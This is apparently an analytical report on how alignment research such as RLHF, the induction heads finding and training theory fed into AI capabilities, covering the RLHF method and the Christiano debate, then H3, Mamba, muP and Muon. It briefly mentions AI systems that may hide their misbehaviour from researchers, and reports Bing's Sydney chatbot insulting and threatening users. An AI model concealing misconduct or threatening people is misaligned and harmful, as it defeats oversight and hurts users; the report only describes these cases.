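The optimists reasonably answered that quicker proofs make it easier to find good definitions. A theorist can propose a definition of honesty, have an AI system derive its consequences overnight, and drop it in the morning if it applies to a thermostat but not to a careful witness. This should help most with questions that are already nearly precise, such as how to break a neural network into parts that each do a recognisable job, and less with questions such as whether different starting points for moral reasoning lead to the same conclusions.

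*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that AI will favour safety. Safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour. The paper recommends that companies track the automation of safety research and capabilities research separately. OpenAI has published related figures on research effort. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at the company, measured in weeks of work, rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area. OpenAI attributed this partly to new hires and to staff who moved into safety work. The figure measures effort, so it doesn't show whether AI made that effort more productive.

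If AI helps most where questions are already precise, it will speed up theory about trained networks first, because the loss, the weights and the data are all exactly defined. Engineers are also most likely to use that theory, so spillover into capabilities could increase before AI makes much progress on the vaguer questions that many alignment theorists care about most.

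## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: an alignment method that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method rather than a theory, so researchers could test it on existing systems from the start. This report covers it because it is the best-documented spillover from alignment research into capabilities. In 2017 alignment researchers used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs goals that are hard to write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. People who followed the work closely still disagree about how much it sped up AI progress.

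### How people's comparisons become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. A video game supplies a score that can serve as the reward, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is. With RLHF, developers get the reward from people's judgements:

1. People read two or more answers to the same request and say which they prefer.
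2. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into predictions about comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, then

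probability that a person prefers A = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The paper also assumes that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which would lower the 73 percent to about 71.

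The third step can go wrong because the reward model only approximates what people like. A language model trained hard against it may find odd answers that score well and that any person would reject. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

adjusted reward = score − *β* × ln(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 2, *β* is 0.1, and training has made the answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 100 ≈ 0.46 and the adjusted reward is 1.54. An answer that scores 1.8 and is no more likely than before would get a higher adjusted reward.

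### From backflips to ChatGPT

The 2017 paper came from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback. The main advance was reducing how much people had to judge, to less than 1 percent of what the system did.

OpenAI researchers then moved to language. In 2019 they trained models to continue a text in a given style and to summarise, and in 2020 they improved the summaries. That year OpenAI also released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that could do many tasks but often failed to do what the user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which the company built to fix this.

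OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, came before the comparisons and the reward model. The contractors then judged the results on requests from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger. A modest amount of human feedback had improved instruction-following more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The training also made the models worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in more of the original pre-training.

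OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several parts of post-training. Developers often have AI systems make the comparisons, and for mathematics and programming they can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

### What people predicted

The inventors expected their method to make AI more useful. Christiano and colleagues wrote that being able to train systems on hard-to-specify goals "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL", meaning reinforcement learning with neural networks. In the same introduction, they gave worries about misaligned AI as a reason for the work. They predicted this wider impact and roughly how it would happen. Feedback that took little human time would make it possible to train AI on tasks that have no score. But they gave no date, and their examples were a robot that cleans a table or scrambles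 an egg.

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, also misjudged his own schedule. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018 and that the work took about two and a half times as long as he had expected. A prototype in mid-2017, built on an older kind of language model, did not look promising enough to scale up. Most machine learning researchers he had talked to before then thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. A forecaster in 2017 would have had to predict much better language models to foresee ChatGPT, and nothing in the method indicated when those would arrive.

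Others later made a more specific prediction. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the post's main critic recalls arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. The critic also remembers, but admits this may be wrong, that Christiano thought such a large effect unlikely because companies interested only in capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if it were worth so much. Christiano replied that he had always expected others to adopt RLHF once it mattered commercially.

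The critic seems to have been right about the obstacle, but both accounts date from after ChatGPT's success. InstructGPT is better evidence of what people could have known. OpenAI trained it mainly on requests from its own customers and published the results in March 2022, so any reader could then see that the method had a commercial use. Far fewer people foresaw how many users a chatbot would attract eight months later.

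### Did other methods work nearly as well?

Christiano's first argument that RLHF had done little to speed up AI capabilities was that it was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He wrote that imitation learning worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

The comparison between the small InstructGPT and GPT-3 can't test this, because InstructGPT was trained with both imitation and RLHF, and GPT-3 with neither. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT won 73 percent of comparisons against a baseline, apparently the model that had only imitated the contractors' examples. In the Bradley–Terry example, that is a difference of one point in score. This is a clear improvement, but people still liked the imitating model's answer at least as much about a quarter of the time.

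The same paper tests another substitute, fine-tuning on public language tasks written as instructions, which researchers at other organisations had already done. GPT-3 did worse when OpenAI trained it on two collections of these tasks, FLAN and T0, than when OpenAI trained it to imitate the contractors. The public tasks had little in common with what customers wanted, which was mostly to generate text. So part of InstructGPT's advantage came from having suitable requests and examples, which a competitor could have collected without inventing a reward model.

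The thread's participants looked for evidence in OpenAI's later models.

| Model | Released | Refined by | How people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nothing after pre-training | Through an interface for developers |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Imitating written examples and the outputs that people rated highest | Through an interface for developers |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | RLHF with a reward model | Through an interface for developers |
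| ChatGPT | November 2022 | RLHF, for conversation | On a free web page |

Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement over text-davinci-002. Another commenter had found conversations with the earlier model unimpressive and noticed a large improvement on ChatGPT's first day. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI said that models trained by the same method might have used different data, and OpenAI could also have made other improvements at the same time.

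It is also unclear whether text-davinci-002 counts as an alternative to RLHF. OpenAI had people rate the model's outputs and then trained it to imitate the best ones. Some researchers call that RLHF because people's ratings guide the training. If alignment researchers' work on human feedback also led OpenAI to this method, its success doesn't show that the company could have succeeded without that work.

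In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, insulted and threatened some users, which gave the critic another argument. The critic accepted an outside guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney only to imitate conversations, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. Others in the thread thought Microsoft had done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF with a reward model.

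One commenter guessed that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why Christiano and the critic disagreed about the same models. A test that averages over ordinary requests shows a modest gain, but a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries about the worst thing the chatbot might say to a journalist. "Nearly as well" is probably fair for the average answer but too generous for the worst ones.

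### Would others have done it anyway?

The idea predates 2017. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Those papers dealt with much simpler tasks, and the 2017 team made the approach work with large neural networks. By 2019 several other groups had used human feedback to train systems for dialogue, translation and summarising. Without the 2017 paper, someone would very likely have combined the same pieces within a few years.

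The critic's best evidence is the slow response of other companies. Nearly two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, not a year and a half as the critic says. In that time, the critic argues, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind had also built one, a chatbot called Sparrow that it described in September 2022. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's leading researchers, had earlier started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, so Sparrow was not an independent discovery either.

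Christiano replied that he expected John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have built RLHF or something equally good without the alignment team. Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have left the work alone if somebody had made a strong case that it would speed up commercial AI. Schulman also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, so his work is weak evidence of what a company without alignment researchers would have done.

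RLHF was published in 2017, but its commercial use required a language model about as good as GPT-3, which arrived in 2020. By the formula for time gained, if other people would have developed RLHF by 2020, the 2017 paper didn't bring commercial use forward at all. If they would have developed it only in 2022, the gain was two years. The lack of competitors suggests a date after 2020, but we can't infer how long after, because companies had a strong reason to hurry once customers wanted chatbots.

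One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that developing it sooner mattered because alignment researchers could start on the next problem. Both claims can be true if safety researchers could build on RLHF before language models were good enough for a product. But Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3. He had hoped to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, or split hard questions into easier ones, but the models needed to be about 100 times larger than he had expected. The early start was therefore less valuable, because much of the follow-up research also had to wait for better models.

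RLHF may have helped bring about those better models. Dario Amodei, another author of the 2017 paper, later said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, RLHF sped up the development of the models it needed, and the formula underestimates the gain. Christiano thinks safety researchers' role in training large language models is a stronger argument that they did harm than their work on RLHF. He also points out that engineers with no connection to alignment had invented the transformer, the network design behind these models, and that the idea of pre-training it on text at OpenAI came from Alec Radford, whose reasons were also unrelated to alignment. It is much harder to say how fast OpenAI would have scaled up its models without its safety team.

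### The $10 billion estimate

The critic's best guess was that ChatGPT alone had an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. This estimate covers the whole industry and is separate from Microsoft's new $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which van der Merwe and Stafforini report in issue #7 of their newsletter *Future Matters*.

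Christiano first called the estimate unreasonable, but much of the disagreement was about the size of total AI investment. The critic put it at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, including large companies' internal spending, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. He still thought people would have discovered how good language models had become anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT moved much of the investment forward by a few months rather than creating it.

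They disagreed more about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. The critic credited RLHF with most of it, on the mistaken grounds that it was the only substantial difference from GPT-3. OpenAI had also used a stronger underlying model, trained it specifically for conversation, and let anybody use it free in a browser. RLHF was not enough on its own, since InstructGPT was also trained with it and had caused far less excitement when developers got access months earlier.

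RLHF may still have been necessary. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen compares ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. He argues that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions. He concludes that practical alignment work is "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. The comparison is persuasive evidence that chatbots need some method of control, but it can't show that the method had to be RLHF, since better imitation training might have prevented most of the same behaviour.

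The two sides also estimated how much sooner the money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what people can. Christiano estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought ChatGPT had sped it up by eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and because the race might get out of control. Since the critic gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT, RLHF's contribution would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought good conversational examples would have worked about as well as RLHF, which would make its share very small. He separately guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

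These are guesses that nobody can check. They also don't measure how much sooner the product arrived. RLHF could have brought a usable chatbot forward by a year but AGI by only a few weeks, if chips and other research limited progress in between.

The AI safety company Conjecture thought that even small accelerations were dangerous. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure, so one can't assume somebody else would soon have picked up a good idea. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step. A small circle of hobbyists used the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and developers then began training models to reason this way. This is a good reason to doubt Christiano's assumption that others would have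 acted in time.

Conjecture's second argument is weaker. Conjecture argues that because AI progress is roughly exponential, a small gain early on has large effects later. Suppose capabilities double every year, on some scale, and a new method adds 5 percent once. The absolute difference keeps growing, but every later level arrives only about 0.07 years sooner, or a little under four weeks. The time gained grows only if the method also raises the rate of growth, for example by attracting investment that leads to more investment.

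Christiano expected the opposite, that part of any gain would shrink. Without RLHF, he argued, progress would have been slower at first because people would have underestimated language models for longer, but faster once they noticed and caught up. Conjecture replied that revealing what existing models can do itself advances capabilities, and that nobody knew which of those capabilities were safe. The surge of spending after ChatGPT fits Christiano's account of how people catch up, but it also shows how much can depend on when they notice, as the critic had argued.

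## Induction heads: from explaining language models to designing them

RLHF is a procedure that engineers could copy. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks, mostly produce explanations, and an explanation improves capabilities only if somebody uses it to build something. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published an explanation of how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. By the end of that year, a group at Stanford had used it to help design a kind of language model that needs less computation. Several large models now use designs derived from that one, but researchers disagree about how much interpretability contributed to them.

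### What an induction head does

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between tokens. An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each token, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

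An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If B followed A before, and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely to come next. Take the text "Mrs Zorb waved at Mrs", and count each word as one token. Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. "Zorb" now carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
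2. The induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with this information. "Zorb" matches, so the head copies "Zorb" forward as the likely next token.

If "Zorb" scores 5 and the other four tokens score 0, the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two scores to five, gives "Zorb" a weight of exp(5) / (exp(5) + 4), or about 0.97. The trick works even if the name never appeared in training, because it doesn't depend on which names usually follow "Mrs".

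Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In the 34 transformers they studied, most of it appeared abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning shifted too. Some heads also matched tokens that were similar but not identical, such as a word and its translation. The evidence was strong for small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational for large ones.

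"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives safety reasons for the work. The researchers hoped that people who understood a model's internal structures could address its safety problems more systematically. In-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long text. And if one ability can appear abruptly during training, a dangerous one might too.

### What attention costs

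Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per head, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 2 million for 2,000. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford laboratory that has developed several alternatives to attention, notes that going from 32,000 tokens to 64,000 requires four times as much computation for attention. While a transformer generates text, it must also keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory.

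A state space model (SSM) instead keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it with each new token:

*x*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *u*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the state after token *t*, *u*ₜ is that token as a list of numbers, and *A* and *B* are learned in training. Generating twice as much text takes about twice as much computation. But the state has to contain everything the model will need later, and early SSMs applied the same *A* and *B* to every token, important or not. These models did well on audio but poorly on language.

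### H3 and Hyena

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction test, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by one of the letters again, and has to give that letter's number. Models with only two layers scored as follows.

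| Type of layer | Induction | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D, an SSM | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces, an SSM with an added multiplication | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older SSMs were bad at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens across a sequence. H3 combines two SSMs with two multiplications to do both. In simplified form, the part of the layer that handles the letter "a" processes the sequence "a 2 c 4 a" like this:

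1. The first SSM delays its input by one step, so it outputs 1 immediately after an "a" and 0 everywhere else.
2. The layer multiplies that output by the current number. The 2 gets through because it follows "a", and the 4 becomes 0.
3. The second SSM keeps a running total, which stays at 2.
4. The layer multiplies the total by 1 if the current token is "a" and by 0 if it isn't. At the final "a", the output is 2.

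The delay does the job of the previous-token head, and the later steps do the induction head's lookup.

The new layer also had lower perplexity on real text than the older SSMs. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. At 125 million parameters, H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the older SSMs and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 for the rest reached 19.6, better than the transformer. A larger hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size.

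However, adding two attention layers also improved Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction test, from 24.0 to 19.8, almost level with the H3 hybrid. At this size, the redesigned layer added very little once a model had a small amount of attention to handle recall.

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the remaining attention. They made the recall tests harder, with longer sequences and more distinct tokens, and used the results to choose between designs. Their layer replaces the SSMs with long convolutions (weighted sums over all earlier tokens) and allows more multiplications. On recall across 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 percent and H3 scored 0.6 percent. At 355 million parameters, Hyena came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity using about 20 percent less training compute. The layer ran 100 times as fast as an optimised version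 of attention at 64,000 tokens, but Hyena models were slightly slower than transformers at 2,000.

When Poli and colleagues announced Hyena, they wrote that it "would not have been possible without" three kinds of earlier work: long-sequence models, ways of specifying long convolutions, and "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers", including the paper by Olsson and colleagues.

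### Mamba and the hybrid models

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built on H3's design and named induction heads as one of two tasks that motivated their changes. The other was selective copying, in which a model has to repeat certain tokens and ignore the filler scattered between them. H3 got 57 percent on it and Hyena 30 percent. Gu and Dao's solution was to let the update depend on the token. In the simplest case the state is a single number:

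*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *x*ₜ

In this formula, *h* is the state, *x*ₜ is the new input, and the model computes *g*ₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from that input. If the state is 5 and a filler token with value 9 arrives, *g*ₜ = 0 leaves the state at 5. For a token worth remembering, *g*ₜ = 1 replaces the 5 with that token's value.

Mamba scored 99.8 percent on selective copying. After training on induction sequences of 256 tokens, it solved sequences of more than a million tokens, while no other method tested got past 512. It also matched a strong transformer on language modeling at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

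Developers have since put layers of this kind into much larger models, nearly always alongside attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jamba, released in 2024, has about one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Together AI built StripedHyena by grafting parts of transformers and Hyena together. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists large hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and the Kimi team, among others, that match pure transformers at much higher efficiency. The savings depend on the length of the text. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) compares models of about 3 billion parameters that generate text in blocks. At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid needed 39 percent as much computing per token as the attention version, and the pure Mamba model needed 26 percent. At 1,024 tokens, the three needed about the same amount.

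H3 and Hyena themselves have held up less well. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) set a harder recall test, with 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. In the largest models they trained, attention gave the right answer a probability of 100 percent, compared with 90 percent for Mamba, 30 percent for Hyena and 1 percent for H3.

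H3's one-step delay did last. It corresponds to a short convolution in Mamba, which mixes each token with the few before it. When Arora and colleagues removed this convolution, Mamba could no longer learn the test at all. Lahoti and colleagues have since done without the convolution, but their new update rule combines each token with the previous one, which has a similar effect.

Attention is also still in use. Tan and colleagues compared 11 of the best open-weight models and found that retrieving individual earlier tokens still plays a role. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the best closed models use these layers.

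### Dividing the credit

A 2023 forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as a real example of a danger its author had thought mostly theoretical. The post concluded that understanding AI systems better does lead to capability advances, but predicted that H3 and Hyena "will probably not shorten AI timelines much" and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter added that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but none had reached the best models.

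The prediction was reasonable for H3 and Hyena but too dismissive of their descendants. The post also overstated interpretability's role by quoting the Hyena announcement's acknowledgment without the two other kinds of work listed first.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, had also thought that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve leading models. After reading the Mamba paper, Chan thought the case for this was much weaker, and called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability spills over into capabilities. Chan still gave interpretability little of the credit, because testing architectures on toy tasks was an old idea and Gu and Dao hadn't used the measurements from the induction heads paper.

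The history of the tests supports Chan. Arora and colleagues cite associative-recall experiments going back to 2014, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper. Gu and Dao trace their copying tasks to 2016 and 2019. In its account of H3, Hazy Research credits Gated State Spaces as the inspiration and doesn't mention interpretability. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to take the tests seriously. If copying from earlier text underlies most in-context learning, an SSM that fails on toy sequences will probably be bad at language too. Fu and colleagues cite that argument when they introduce their tests.

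Chan was thinking of credit in terms of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each contribution's share of the credit is the fraction of possible orders in which it arrives last, completing the result. If H3 needed SSMs, recall tests and the interpretability finding, each would come last in two of the six possible orders and get a third of the credit.

If either the tests or the finding alone would have been enough to reveal the problem with SSMs, the finding gets a sixth of the credit, because it completes the result in only one of the six possible orders, after SSMs and before the tests. The tests also get a sixth, and SSMs get two thirds. H3 would have arrived just as soon without the finding, so a contribution can deserve some credit even if it saved no time.

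The second case is probably closer to the truth. Hazy Research already knew that its SSMs lagged on language, other groups were working on the same problem, and recall was a familiar test for networks that keep a running state. Nobody had yet used this eight-year-old test to fix SSMs, but SSMs that worked well on long sequences had existed for only about a year. The finding may have brought H3 forward by a few months. It probably did less for Mamba, whose main improvement, as Gu and Dao point out, generalises the gates in older recurrent networks.

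### Whether anyone predicted it

H3 appeared less than ten months after the paper by Olsson and colleagues, and Jamba about two years after it. Both delays are much shorter than the 6.7-year average for papers that patents cite directly.

It is unclear whether anyone predicted this use. Some people already worried that understanding neural networks would help others build better ones, and Nate Soares has advised keeping some interpretability research private, but that general worry didn't specify how or when this would happen. A forecaster who followed both fields in March 2022 could have worked out how. Attention was known to need a lot of compute, SSMs needed less but were bad at language, and the new paper described something attention did that a replacement would also have to do. This forecast required no idea that was still missing, whereas predicting number theory's use in cryptography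 would have required the idea of a public key.

The size of the effect was harder to foresee, since the case study got it wrong even though H3 and Hyena were already published. One commenter on the case study proposed judging research by its aim. They argued that exploratory work like Anthropic's turns up whatever is easiest to find, which is mostly useful for capabilities, while research into what models value should mainly help alignment. Another doubted that a new insight necessarily helps an easier problem more, because one more way to make progress may hardly matter if there are already many.

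The hybrids give some support to the second commenter. Several of them use a layer called Gated DeltaNet instead of Mamba's, and Lahoti and colleagues trace that layer to work published in 2021, before the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Engineers looking for a more efficient substitute for attention had more than one way to get one.

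## Theories of neural network training: two that were used and one still open

Olsson and colleagues explained a behavior of trained transformers, while other theorists study training itself, which alignment researchers and capabilities engineers both want to control. Work on infinitely wide networks led to maximal update parametrization, a set of rules that lets engineers find good settings for a large model by experimenting on a small one. A geometric account of gradient descent helped inspire Muon, an optimizer that the Chinese company DeepSeek has used on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The people behind both wanted to improve training, so neither is a spillover from alignment research, but they show how engineers come to use theories of training. Alignment researchers have adopted singular learning theory, and it is still unclear whether it will change how developers train models.

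### Finding settings on a small model

Before a training run, engineers have to choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. One of the most important is the learning rate, the step size *η* in gradient descent. The best learning rate depends on the network's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang and colleagues trained simple image classifiers in the usual way and found that the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between a width of 256 and a width of 8,192. The widest network trained very badly or not at all with the learning rate that was best for the narrowest. But testing settings directly on a large model can take a full training run for each guess.

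Theorists study infinitely wide networks because a sum of many numbers is easier to predict than a sum of a few. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 numbers, each of them 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total's size will typically be around 100, the square root of 10,000. If the signs all agree, it will be 10,000. A network starts with random weights, which engineers normally scale so that random sums stay about the same size at any width. Training then pushes the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With the usual settings, the output after a single training step grows without limit as the network gets wider.

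Maximal update parametrization prevents this by giving each kind of layer its own scaling rule. For hidden layers, the ones between input and output, trained with the popular optimizer Adam, the rule is

*η* for the large model = *η* for the small model × (small width / large width)

Adam changes every weight by roughly *η*, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose *η* is 0.001 and each input to a unit is about 1. With 256 inputs, one step can change the unit's output by 256 × 0.001, or about 0.26. With 4,096 inputs, the change would be 16 times as large, about 4.1. The rule divides *η* by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to about 0.26.

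Engineers could have found this one rule by trial and error, but the full set would have been harder to find because several settings have to change together. The weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers need the same learning rate at every width, so an engineer who lowers the rate for the whole network stops the blow-up but leaves those weights almost untrained. The rules also change the starting size of the output weights and how attention scores depend on width.

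Yang and colleagues tested the method on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a network with about 13 million parameters, using about as much compute in total as pre-training BERT-large once. With the best combination, BERT-large beat the published results. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, they searched on a network with 40 million parameters, using 7 percent of the compute needed to pre-train the full model. Trying ten combinations on the full model would have taken more than 140 times as much compute as this search.

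The new GPT-3 also did about as well as a published model twice its size, but the settings may not fully explain this. The team trained it at higher precision than the original because of numerical problems, and their rerun of the original used a different form of attention by mistake. The finding that the search took little compute doesn't depend on that comparison.

Theory clearly came first here. The paper is the fifth in a series and calls the method the first major practical benefit of the theory in the earlier papers. The same researchers worked on both the theory and the method, so nobody had to discover the theory in an unfamiliar field. Engineers were already guessing large models' settings from small ones, so the theorists had a definite problem to solve. For the same reason, someone would probably have found workable rules by experiment eventually, though probably not the whole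 set at once.

The theory was still incomplete when it became useful. It covers changes in width, but the evidence that settings also carry over to deeper networks and longer training runs came from experiments. It also doesn't explain why the method saves money. For that, the small network must be wide enough to share the large one's best settings but narrow enough to perform worse, since otherwise the large one would be unnecessary. Yang and colleagues found that such widths exist but left explaining why to future work.

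### How Muon changes the weights

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, grids in which each row holds the weights of one unit. The gradient for each matrix is a matrix of the same shape. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called a singular value. Muon averages recent gradients, keeps the patterns in that average and sets all their strengths to about 1.

Take a layer with only four weights, whose gradient has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It is the sum of two patterns:

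- 4 times the matrix with rows (½, ½) and (½, ½)
- 2 times the matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½)

If we ignore the learning rate and the minus sign, three optimizers would use this gradient as follows. Adam without its running averages keeps only the sign of each gradient entry (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024, *Old Optimizer, New Norm*).

| Optimizer | Rows of the update | Strength of the ½, ½ pattern | Strength of the ½, −½ pattern |
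|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam, without averages | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, without averages | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In this example, Adam doesn't move along the weaker pattern at all, while Muon moves equally far along both. In real transformers, a few strong patterns tend to dominate the updates. Muon's developers speculated that the weak ones also matter for learning, and that other optimizers move too little along them.

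Finding the patterns exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. In a simple version, each round replaces a strength *x* by

2*x* − 1.5*x*³ + 0.5*x*⁵

A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 0.999 after two. The computer can do this for all the strengths at once by multiplying matrices, without working out the patterns. Muon runs five rounds of a faster, rougher version, which typically adds less than 1 percent to the computation of a training run.

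### Theory came first, by a few weeks

In September 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse showed that Shampoo, an established optimizer, would make the same kind of update as Muon if it stopped accumulating information from earlier steps. They also explained why the update might be a good one. Suppose the weights may change by any matrix whose strengths are all at most 1. In the example, the predicted fall in the loss is 4 times the strength of one pattern plus 2 times the strength of the other. The best choice is 1 for both, which gives a predicted fall of 6. Adam's update, scaled down to fit the limit, has strengths of 1 and 0, so its predicted fall is 4.

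An appendix to the paper recommended Newton–Schulz iteration for the calculation. Bernstein, who had been posting about the theory for several months, sent the paper to Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher working on a new optimizer. On 15 October the optimizer, Muon, set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The run was 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. Seven people set the next twelve records, all using Muon.

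Experiments settled much of the design. Jordan found that Muon worked better if it averaged the gradients before equalising the strengths, and that the first and last layers should still be trained with an older optimizer. Theory had given a reason to treat the first layer differently, but not the last.

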